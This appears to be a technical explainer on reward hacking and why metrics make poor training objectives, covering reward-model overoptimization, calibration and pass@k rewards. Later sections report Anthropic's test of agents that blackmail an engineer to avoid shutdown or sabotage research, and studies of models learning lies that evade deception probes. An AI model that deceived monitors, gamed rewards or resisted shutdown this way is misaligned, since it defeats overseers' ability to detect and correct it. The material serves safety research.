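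Newer reward models still have this problem. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of ranking accuracy, predict well how reward models will perform in best-of-n sampling, but for PPO training a high score is necessary but not sufficient. Best-of-n performance isn't a reliable test for PPO either. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared several ways of training a 3-billion-parameter reward model, using a 13-billion-parameter one as the gold standard. Three performed similarly in best-of-n, but two of those quickly led to reward hacking under PPO.

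Developers can also collect fresh preferences on the policy's new responses and retrain the reward model. If they do this k times at equal distances, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that the final gold score will increase by βd log k. Going from one reward model to two would then help as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in later experiments, in which retraining slowed overoptimization but each round helped less than the one before. All these methods allow more useful training before the true reward falls, but developers still need to measure the true reward separately.

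### Extra reward for answers that are already good

Even when a reward model ranks responses correctly, its highest scores can distort training. Wang and colleagues consider two responses that people would prefer to a reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. Their Bradley–Terry scores are 4.6 and 6.9 points above the reference. With the reverse KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(R/β), where R is the response's score and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1, the extra 2.3 points make the second response's multiplier ten times as large as the first's. If the reference was already good, people would hardly notice the difference between the two responses, and the reward model may not measure it reliably.

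Wang and colleagues therefore replace the score r with log σ(r − r_ref), the logarithm of the probability that the response beats the reference. In their example, this raises the second response's relative probability by only 1%. Fu and colleagues use the probability itself, σ(r − r_ref). The table shows each reward's slope, which is how much the reward rises per extra point of score.

| Score minus reference score | Chance of beating the reference | Slope of raw score | Slope of log-sigmoid | Slope of sigmoid |
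|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 12% | 1 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 88% | 1 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 98% | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The log-sigmoid has an upper limit but no lower one, so it gives a strong incentive to fix bad responses and little incentive to improve good ones. The sigmoid has both limits, so it also gives a weak signal for very bad responses.

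Subtracting the reference score is essential because Bradley–Terry scores contain an arbitrary constant. Without the subtraction, if a prompt's scores all happened to be high, they would fall on the flat part of the log-sigmoid curve, and the policy would learn almost nothing from that prompt. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set the reference at the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores for each prompt. Subtracting the reference alone made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid alone made results worse.

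A small version of Google's PaLM 2 was trained to be helpful or harmless, and two larger models that played no part in the training judged its answers. The transformed reward gave a higher win rate than the raw reward at every level of KL divergence from the original model. It also made the model less likely to format answers as lists or tell users to consult a professional, two habits that the raw reward had encouraged.

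The log-sigmoid also helps when developers add up several rewards. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another has a 45% chance on one and 99% on the other. Each response's two raw scores add up to the same total. With the log-sigmoid, the first response becomes about 1.8 times as likely relative to the second, because adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities of doing well on each.

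Fu and colleagues compared nine setups, including one that used the raw score, by training Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO for one epoch. They used DeepSeek-V3 to judge the results. The table shows some of the results, with win rates against the starting model, adjusted for length.

| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
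| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Reward model made by averaging the weights of five others | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The failure of clipping suggests that limiting the reward isn't enough, perhaps because this limit rises with the policy's scores. The sigmoid also helped more when training on the raw score went badly. Qwen3-4B-Base showed no clear collapse with the raw score, and the sigmoid helped it less. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid does little to improve the best version of a model saved during training. Its main benefit is keeping performance high for longer, which gives developers more time to stop training.

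The sigmoid's effect was also smaller with GRPO. Fu and colleagues suggest that much of its benefit comes from stabilizing the critic, a network that PPO trains to predict future rewards and that GRPO doesn't use. GRPO's normalization may also weaken the effect. If two responses score 4 and 6 points above the reference, the sigmoid shrinks the difference between them from 2 to 0.016, but dividing by the group's standard deviation makes it large again. A developer who wants training to put little weight on small differences between good answers should therefore avoid normalizing within each group after applying the sigmoid.

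### Differentiating through the reward model

The training described so far used only the reward model's score. Because the reward model is a neural network, software can also compute how that score would change if the response changed slightly. Language models can't easily use this information because they choose discrete tokens, but diffusion models for images can. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it over many steps, and the finished image is a smooth function of the model's parameters.

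*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) introduced DRaFT, which uses the chain rule to trace the score back through the image and all 50 steps that produced it. A version that needs less compute goes back through only the last few steps. AlignProp, a similar method, also differentiates through the whole process. Policy gradient methods use only the score of each finished image, while DRaFT also uses how every pixel affects that score. According to the survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025), DRaFT reached higher rewards faster than methods based on reinforcement learning.

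An accurate score can have a misleading slope. Suppose that image quality rises with a slope of 1 as some feature x increases, and that the reward model adds a tiny ripple, 0.01 × sin(1000x). The ripple never changes a score by more than 0.01, so it hardly affects ranking accuracy. But the ripple's slope ranges from −10 to 10, so the score's slope ranges from −9 to 11. A generator that follows this slope may mostly learn to add invisible patterns that raise the reward model's score. Comparing the scores of two images whose x values differ by 0.1 gives a slope between 0.8 and 1.2, which is close to the true slope of 1.

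*Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) generates two slightly different images from the same starting noise and trains the model towards the one with the higher score. The paper warns that a reward model's raw derivatives can point towards effective ways of hacking it. However, using only scores does not protect against larger errors, as happened with the image generators in *Pref-GRPO*.

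Researchers still develop methods that use the derivatives. *Dichotomous Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that noisy gradients make training unstable when they pass back through the denoising steps. *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning* (2026) avoids passing gradients through those steps by computing the reward's gradient once, on the finished image, and reusing it at every noise level. It also describes a method by Kim and Sim that makes the gradient more robust by slightly perturbing the model's parameters and the generated images. A faster rise in reward doesn't by itself show that any of these methods makes better images, because a generator that exploits the reward model also raises the reward quickly.

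## Why are evaluation metrics often poor training objectives?

A reported metric may be a bad training objective even when a program can check each answer, so that developers don't need a reward model and the grades contain few errors for a model to learn to exploit. Accuracy often has no usable gradient, and a model can reach a calibration error of zero with confidence scores that carry no information about which answers are correct. Pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, can rise while single attempts get worse. A test can also stop measuring what it was meant to measure once a model has trained on similar cases.

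### Accuracy

The accuracy of a model's most likely answers has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so developers usually train on cross-entropy instead. This loss, also used for ordinary text, is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct answer. Raising the logit of the correct answer lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − p, so the gradient is nonzero until p reaches 1.

A model's cross-entropy loss can improve while its accuracy falls. Suppose a model chooses between two answers on each of two questions. If it gives both correct answers a probability of 51%, its accuracy is 100% and its average loss is 0.67. If it gives them 99% and 49%, its accuracy falls to 50%, but its average loss improves to 0.36. A developer who trains on cross-entropy therefore still has to measure accuracy.

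Reinforcement learning can optimize accuracy directly because it samples answers instead of always taking the most likely one. If the model samples the correct answer with probability p, its average accuracy is p, which rises with that answer's logit at a rate of p(1 − p). When p is 0.001, this rate is about 0.001, while cross-entropy falls at a rate of 0.999. Training on cross-entropy can therefore teach a model a known answer that it almost never gives, but reinforcement learning has to sample the answer first.

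GRPO also gets no update from a group whose responses are all right or all wrong. With eight responses per question, each with probability p of being right, this happens less than 1% of the time when p is 0.5, 43% of the time when p is 0.1 or 0.9, and 92% of the time when p is 0.01 or 0.99. The method in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) discards such groups and steers lopsided ones towards four correct responses out of eight. Because this pushes training accuracy towards 50%, training accuracy is a poor guide to progress, and the paper measures progress on separate benchmarks.

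Rewarding accuracy also encourages overconfidence. Suppose the evidence leaves a 70% chance that answer A is right and a 30% chance that B is. A policy that gives A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while one that always gives A is right 70% of the time. Training therefore pushes the policy's probability of A towards 100%, even though the evidence supports only 70%. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) gives the same reason for expecting this reward to produce overconfident models.

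### Calibration error

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It groups answers by confidence into bins, often ten, and averages the gap between each bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

A model that reports 70% confidence in every answer and is right 70% of the time has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence doesn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the similar example of a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every picture in a set of half dogs and half cats. Calibration error is still worth reporting alongside accuracy. As the only training objective, though, it would give a model no reason to be informative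 or even right, because a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence also has a calibration error of zero.

The binned estimate can be too high or too low. It can be too low because errors within a bin cancel. Suppose a model assigns 61% confidence to its answers on some questions and gets 69% of them right, and assigns 69% confidence on equally many others and gets 61% right. Both groups fall in the bin from 60% to 70%, where average confidence and accuracy are both 65%, so the measured error is 0 instead of 8 points. Kumar and colleagues prove that binning never raises the true error and can hide almost all of it. In a test on an image classifier, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, while finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as large.

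With few answers per bin, the estimate tends to be too high, because chance alone creates gaps between confidence and accuracy, and taking their absolute value stops them from cancelling. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers with 70% confidence, the gap in that bin averages 11 percentage points. With 1,000 answers, it averages about 1 point. Using more bins to fix the first problem makes this one worse because each bin then holds fewer answers.

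If the metric squares the gap in each bin, subtracting a(1 − a)/(n − 1) from the squared gap removes the average effect of chance, where n is the number of answers in the bin and a is the share that are correct. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) recommends such corrections for testing whether a model is calibrated, because the uncorrected estimate leads developers to reject well-calibrated models too often. But even an exact calibration error would be zero for a model that always gives 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time.

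### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule is a score whose average is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being right. The best-known example is the Brier score, (q − y)², where q is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is p, the average score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

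Its slope with respect to q is 2(q − p), so minimizing it always pushes the stated confidence towards p. The remaining term, p(1 − p), depends on how well the model separates questions it can answer from those it can't. The model that always says 70% has a Brier score of 0.21. Another model might say 90% on half of the questions and 50% on the rest, and be right at those rates. Both models have the same accuracy and a calibration error of zero, but the second has a Brier score of 0.17.

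The Brier score is good to report because it is an average over individual answers, so it needs no bins and a sample gives an unbiased estimate. It is also good to train on, as long as the developer handles the gradient correctly. *Narrow Decision Models* describes a method for a model that chooses among fixed options. If p_a is the probability of option a, and c_a is 1 if that option is right and 0 otherwise, the model samples an option and receives a reward of c_a − p_a. With the reward treated as a constant, the average policy gradient is:

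E[(c_a − p_a) ∇log p_a] = Σ (c_a − p_a) ∇p_a = −½ ∇Σ (c_a − p_a)²

The last sum is the Brier score over all the options, so training lowers it. Without the stop-gradient, the software would also differentiate the p_a inside the reward, and a model with 70% evidence for one of two answers would settle on 60% instead of 70%.

### Rewarding a model for stating its confidence

Language models that write out their reasoning can also write a confidence score after the answer. This creates a new problem, because the model now controls both the confidence and the chance of being right. The Brier score alone is perfect for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore combined it with a reward for correctness:

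reward = y − (q − y)²

If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is still p. The average reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. The model therefore gets the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

This doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalties have no upper limit. If it replaces the Brier term, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets 0. Such an answer gets a higher average reward whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

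Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often be uncertain. The table compares their reward with the usual reward for correctness alone, and includes average results on six datasets not used in training.

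| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

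Training with the correctness reward produced the scores we would expect from a model that is right 63% of the time and always claims to be certain. Adding the Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error and barely reduced accuracy. On mathematics problems, it reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

The improvement looks more modest when measured by Brier score. A model with 62.1% accuracy that gave every answer 62.1% confidence would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.235, not much worse than the 0.21 that Damani and colleagues achieved. Most of the drop in calibration error could therefore come from lowering the model's confidence on all answers. The model did get somewhat better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. It gave a random correct answer higher confidence than a random wrong one 69% of the time, up from 50% with the correctness reward.

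The combined reward also measures how useful a model is on average to people with different standards, if all standards count equally. Suppose a user accepts an answer only if the model's confidence is at least t, and scores each accepted answer as y − t. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) shows that averaging this score over every t from 0 to 1 and doubling it gives exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used.

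Later papers found difficulties in training on this reward, even though its optimum is right:

- A correct answer with 0% confidence earns 0, the same as a wrong answer with 0% confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) warns that this overlap may make learning sensitive to the training data, and proposes a reward of at least 1 for correct answers and at most 0 for wrong ones.
- When a model is overconfident, a step that improves accuracy tends to worsen calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves this for models whose confident answers are more often correct. Making correct answers more common then also makes confident ones more common, when the model should be getting less confident.
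- *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that training learns only from confidence values that the model samples. A model that always writes "95%" never finds out that "60%" would have earned more.

### Measuring pass@k

If a model solves a question with probability p on each attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@k matters most when a program can pick out the correct attempt, for example by running tests on code. *What Broke & Why* describes pass@1 as a measure of reliability and pass@k as a measure of coverage, the range of problems the model can solve at all.

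The standard estimate uses n attempts, of which c are correct:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose only wrong ones. The estimate is the share of sets of k attempts that contain a correct one. It is unbiased because each set is a fair sample of k attempts. With 2 correct attempts out of 16, the estimate of pass@8 is 0.77. Substituting the observed success rate of 2/16 for p in 1 − (1 − p)^8 gives 0.66, and this method underestimates pass@8 on average. The same n attempts give estimates for every k up to n, but *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) proves that no unbiased estimate exists when n is smaller than k.

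Training on pass@1 can lower pass@k. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of two questions, so its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@64 is 99.9%. If training makes it always solve one and never solve the other, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@64 falls to 50%. According to *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that trained models do worse at large k than the models they started from, which led several groups to train on pass@k directly.

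### Training on pass@k

For a single question, the chain rule gives:

∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k − 1) ∇p

The gradient of pass@k is therefore the gradient of pass@1 multiplied by a factor that depends on how hard the question is. The table shows this factor for k = 8. Pass@8 is also the chance that a group of eight attempts contains at least one success to learn from.

| Chance of success per attempt | Pass@8 | Gradient factor |
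|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 7.9 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | over 99.99% | 0.0000008 |

Yu (2025), in *Pass@k Metric for RLVR*, concludes from this formula that pass@k is a useful diagnostic but a poor objective. On very hard questions, the factor is close to 8, but the model rarely samples a success, so there is usually nothing to multiply. On questions the model usually solves, the factor is close to zero and learning stops. Yu also argues that training concentrates the policy on solutions it has already found. An undiscovered solution with probability ε has only about a kε chance of appearing in k attempts. As the policy settles on one solution, pass@k and pass@1 become equal. Yu therefore recommends encouraging exploration by other means. The paper supports its argument with mathematics, not experiments.

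Walder and Karkhanis tested the idea by transforming the rewards for each group of attempts. With 16 attempts and k = 8, every correct attempt earns 0.5. A wrong attempt earns 0.23 if one of the 16 is correct and 0.4999 if eight are, because most sets of eight that include it also include a correct attempt. On questions the model can already solve, wrong attempts therefore earn almost as much as correct ones, which leaves the model free to keep trying different approaches. The table compares training on pass@1 with training on pass@8, on test questions that the models had not trained on.

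| Model and task | Pass@1 after pass@1 training | Pass@1 after pass@8 training | Pass@16 after pass@1 training | Pass@16 after pass@8 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, mathematics | 22.2% | 20.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 51.2% | 48.6% | 56.8% | 61.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, coding | 37.7% | 35.8% | 61.0% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coding | 67.4% | 63.6% | 72.8% | 79.3% |
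| Gemma 2 9B, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 2.0% | 26.7% | 8.2% | 44.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 3.3% | 29.7% | 8.0% | 43.1% |

On mathematics and coding, training on pass@8 improved pass@16 but lowered pass@1. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which were very hard for these models, ordinary training stalled, while training on pass@8 greatly improved both metrics. This is strong evidence against the view that pass@k is useless for exploration. Yu is right that training on pass@k can't help with a question the model never solves, but neither can training on pass@1, and these models must have solved some of the puzzles occasionally.

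Training on pass@k can lower average pass@1, even though the gradients of the two metrics point in the same direction for any single question. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains that all questions share the same parameters, so learning one can interfere with another. Suppose a training step raises the success rate on a hard question from 10% to 11% and lowers it on an easy one from 90% to 88%. Average pass@1 falls by half a point, but average pass@8 rises by almost 2 points because the drop on the easy question hardly affects it.

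In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on pass@8 in five separate runs of 500 steps each. On average, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The average gradients for pass@8 and pass@1 pointed in slightly similar directions at the start, but in partly opposite directions at every later check.

Developers can avoid much of this conflict by training on pass@k first and pass@1 afterwards. When Walder and Karkhanis switched from k = 8 to k = 1 after 1,500 steps, the final model had a higher pass@k than one trained on pass@1 throughout, and its pass@1 was no lower. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) tests the same order on logic puzzles. The table shows the pass@1 results.

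| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 10.9% |
| Pass@1 | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| Pass@k | 17.9% | 44.5% |
| Pass@k, then pass@1 | 30.8% | 46.8% |

Pass@k training helped the smaller model a lot and the larger one slightly. Much of the smaller model's gain came from cryptography puzzles, where its score rose from 14% to 97% in the second stage. The larger model reached 96% on those puzzles with ordinary training, so pass@k training may mainly help models that would otherwise get stuck.

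Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability over different responses. When they added entropy to the training objective, a high weight made the model collapse, and lower weights did worse than pass@k training. They got better results by monitoring entropy and using it only to choose the objective for each question. They trained with pass@1 on the half of the questions with the highest entropy and with pass@k on the rest. The resulting model beat those trained on either objective alone.

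The evidence supports pass@k as a temporary objective for hard questions, but it is a poor final objective if users will see only one answer. *What Broke & Why* advises developers to report pass@1 for claims about reliability and pass@k for claims about capability, and not to switch between them to make a result look better.

### Training on cases that resemble the test

A test score is useful because the test stands for a much larger set of situations. Developers can destroy that link without training on the test itself, if they train on cases that resemble it. (Repeatedly choosing between models by their test scores weakens the link too.)

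*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an Anthropic test of whether its Claude models act unethically in fictional dilemmas. Depending on the scenario, an AI agent can sabotage research, frame someone for a crime, or blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical action in 22% of cases.

Researchers first had Claude write thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI behaved well. This reduced the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. Selecting transcripts with a reward model worked even less well, which they attribute to the reward model's poor judgment of such situations. They then generated new transcripts using instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instructions before training. The new responses explained why the AI refused, and the model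 trained on them misbehaved in 3% of cases. With about three times as much data, the rate fell to about 1%.

But training on these scenarios didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

Training on a very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, produced the same improvement on the test. This dataset contained 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the largest set of test-like scenarios. The model trained on it also did best overall on misaligned behaviour in the audit. The improvement depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and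 without that step the rate on the original test was 19%.

Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, although most of this material was not much like the test. In an experiment that started from a base model, this training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues think these methods work because they teach the reasons for good behaviour, but acknowledge that they don't fully understand the effect.

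Two of Anthropic's released models show why interpreting a test score requires knowing what the model was trained on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like those in the test and had a blackmail rate near zero. Claude Opus 4.5 was not trained on such scenarios and scored 0% on the whole test. Yet Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike Sonnet's training data. The models differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a developer who looked only at the test would have thought them equally safe.

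Training on test-like cases can still be sensible when the test covers nearly the whole problem. Kutasov and colleagues give the example of a specific jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. If the developer only wants to block that prompt, success on similar prompts is the goal. The blackmail test was meant to reveal a much broader failure, so a low score after training on similar scenarios was weak evidence that the broader failure had been fixed.

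The advice dataset isn't completely independent of the test either. Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and compared their test scores, so the test influenced which one they judged best. The better audit results are therefore more convincing than the low test score, though the researchers warn that the audits also cover only a limited set of failures.

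## What happens to a probe when its score is used as a reward?

Training a model on cases that resemble a test can make the test score an unreliable measure of the behaviour it is meant to track. A probe has a further weakness because it reads the model's activations, which training changes along with the answers. Researchers have used probes as rewards or penalties in several experiments. The results ranged from more truthful models to models that lied in ways the probe didn't detect.

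### Fitting a probe

Developers fit a probe to labelled responses, such as honest and deceptive ones. For each response, they record the model's activations h at one layer, a list of a few thousand numbers. They then choose weights w and an offset b so that the score

s = σ(w·h + b)

is close to 1 for deceptive responses and close to 0 for honest ones. Here w·h is the weighted sum of the activations, and σ is the sigmoid function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The model itself doesn't change while developers fit the probe.

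Three numbers describe how well the probe works. Recall is the share of deceptive responses it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest responses it flags. Lowering the threshold for a flag raises both. The AUC is the chance that a random deceptive response scores higher than a random honest one, so it doesn't depend on the threshold. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

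All three numbers describe one model's activations on one set of responses, but training can produce kinds of response that the labelled examples didn't cover. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, by Wong, Engels and Nanda, a hallucination probe caught 68% of the fabricated biographies in a labelled set, but only about 30% of those that the model wrote as it learned to fabricate during training.

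Training can also change the activations for the same text. Suppose a model's activation vector h is (1, 0) for deceptive responses and (−1, 0) for honest ones. A probe with weights w = (1, 0) that flags responses with positive w·h makes no mistakes. If training moves the activations to (0, 1) and (0, −1), the old probe scores every response 0, though a new probe with weights (0, 1) would be perfect. If training instead adds 2 to the first component of the original activations, the scores become 3 and 1. The old probe still ranks the responses perfectly, but it flags all of them.

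### Drift without a penalty

Representation drift, a change in how a model encodes a concept, can happen even when the probe's score isn't used in training. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) trained models on coding problems with reinforcement learning and found that activations drifted until a deception detector no longer caught deceptive responses. This happened whether or not training included a penalty based on the detector's score.

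*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a smaller drop in probe performance during GRPO training on a coding reward. Performance fell from 0.864 to 0.714 for a probe fitted before training and to 0.792 for one refitted at every checkpoint, so refitting recovered about half of the drop. According to the paper, this comparison can't distinguish a rearranged representation from lost information.

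Sometimes only the probe's threshold fails, and its ranking still works. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) fitted a probe to tell problems with a derivable answer from problems without one, and a score above 0 meant derivable. After ten training runs that ended in bluffing, underivable problems averaged between 2 and 13, and derivable ones between 22 and 27. The probe's AUC was still 0.92 to 0.99, but the old threshold would misclassify a typical underivable problem as derivable.

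Training doesn't always make a concept's direction drift. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) found directions for concepts such as "shortcut" by averaging the differences in activations between paired sentences. Repeating the procedure after ordinary reinforcement learning gave directions within about 8 degrees of the original ones. But the sentences had nothing to do with coding, so the result doesn't guarantee that a probe will be accurate on the new kinds of code a trained model writes.

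Researchers can separate drift from changes in the text by running the trained model's responses through the original model. Suppose the probe gave deceptive responses an average score of 0.9 before training and 0.3 after it. If the probe gives the new responses 0.7 on the original model's activations, the change in text accounts for 0.2 of the fall and drift accounts for the other 0.4.

### Direct and indirect pressure

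Developers can train a model to lower its probe score in two ways. They can apply direct pressure by including the score in the loss and differentiating through the probe into the activations, or indirect pressure by subtracting the score from the reward.

The gradient of the average score s has two terms, and each method supplies only one of them, as with KL estimates. Direct pressure supplies the pathwise term, E[∇s], which changes the score of a fixed text by changing the model's activations on it. Indirect pressure supplies the score-function term, E[s ∇log π], which changes how often the model writes each text.

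Suppose a model deceives with probability p, which depends on a logit x. A second parameter, a, affects only the activations. The probe scores deceptive responses σ(a) and honest ones 0. The table shows the gradients when p is 0.5 and σ(a) is 0.9.

| Training method | Gradient for x | Gradient for a |
|---|---|---|
| Direct pressure | 0 | 0.045 |
| Indirect pressure | 0.225 | 0 |
| Full gradient of the average score | 0.225 | 0.045 |

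A step under direct pressure lowers a, so the score falls but the model deceives as often as before, while a step under indirect pressure makes the model deceive less by lowering x.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that, under policy gradient methods, a probe penalty gives a model an incentive to write text that the probe misses, but not to change its activations.

Activations can change even without an incentive to change them. In a real model, nearly every parameter that affects the text also affects the activations. If lowering x in the toy model also lowered a, a penalty in the reward would reduce both deception and the probe's ability to detect it. Developers can also create pressure on the activations by selecting models by probe score. If they train ten models and keep the one with the lowest score, they may keep the one whose activations drifted the most.

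The argument also doesn't cover errors that the probe makes from the start, which training can exploit just as it exploits errors in a reward model.

### Three outcomes in a coding task

Earlier studies had rewarded models directly for harmful output, which made evasion more likely than it might be in practice. Taufeeque and colleagues instead built a coding environment in which models learned to cheat by hardcoding answers to the test cases. They then trained models with a penalty from a deception detector and sorted the results into three classes:

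- Honest policy: the model doesn't deceive.
- Obfuscated activations: the model writes deceptive text, but its activations have changed and no longer trigger the detector.
- Obfuscated policy: the model writes deceptive text that the detector misses.

The penalty encouraged only obfuscated policies. Obfuscated activations came from the drift that also occurred without a penalty, so a developer who never trains on a probe still has to check that it works after reinforcement learning.

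Training produced honest models when both the KL penalty and the detector penalty were high enough. This makes sense because the detector penalty reduces the reward for detected cheating, while the KL penalty discourages movement towards unusual text that the detector might misjudge. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that detectors that read activations are viable training signals for tasks that give models an incentive to cheat.

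### Lie detectors in the labelling step

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used a detector only to label training data. They modelled a company with two kinds of rater. Cheap raters prefer lies that they don't notice, while expensive raters recognize lies and prefer the truth. The detector determines which responses the expensive raters check.

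Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 examples, each with a truthful and a deceptive response. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to underage users, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. One response reports the incident and the other denies it.

Cundy and Gleave fitted a detector to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 5% of the data. In the remaining data, they assigned a reward of 1 to truthful responses, −1 to detected lies and 2 to undetected lies. With these rewards, simulated raters preferred an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time.

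They then trained models with GRPO, using a reward model trained on the simulated preferences, and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the labelled pairs without sampling new responses. The table shows results for three of these models on 100 prompts.

| Training method | Detector recall | Deceptive responses |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

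Under GRPO, deception rose abruptly to above 85% once recall fell below about 75%. Under DPO, deception rose gradually and stayed under 25% at realistic levels of recall.

Models learn to deceive much more than they would if the detector missed lies at random. With random misses, a lie would receive an average reward of 2 − 3t, where t is the detector's recall, so lying would be rewarded more than telling the truth only if recall were below 33%. But GRPO samples many responses and reinforces those with high rewards, so a model can settle on lies that the detector rarely catches. DPO gives a model less opportunity to find such lies because it only uses responses from the dataset.

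A better reward model can make this worse by learning more accurately which deceptive responses the detector misses. When Cundy and Gleave replaced their reward model with a stand-in for a more powerful one, deception generally increased at a given detector recall.

The KL penalty mattered most with a mediocre detector. At about 70% recall, models trained with a penalty coefficient β below 0.05 told undetected lies about 90% of the time, while higher values of β pushed deception towards zero. At about 91% recall, β made much less difference. The penalty keeps a model close to the reference policy, which helps here because that policy is fairly honest. It would also keep a model close to a dishonest one.

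The detector always read the original model's activations, so these results come from changes in the trained models' text, not from drift. Many lies from the model that lied 93% of the time still scored well above honest responses but below the detector's threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also caused more false alarms.

### Scoring with a frozen model

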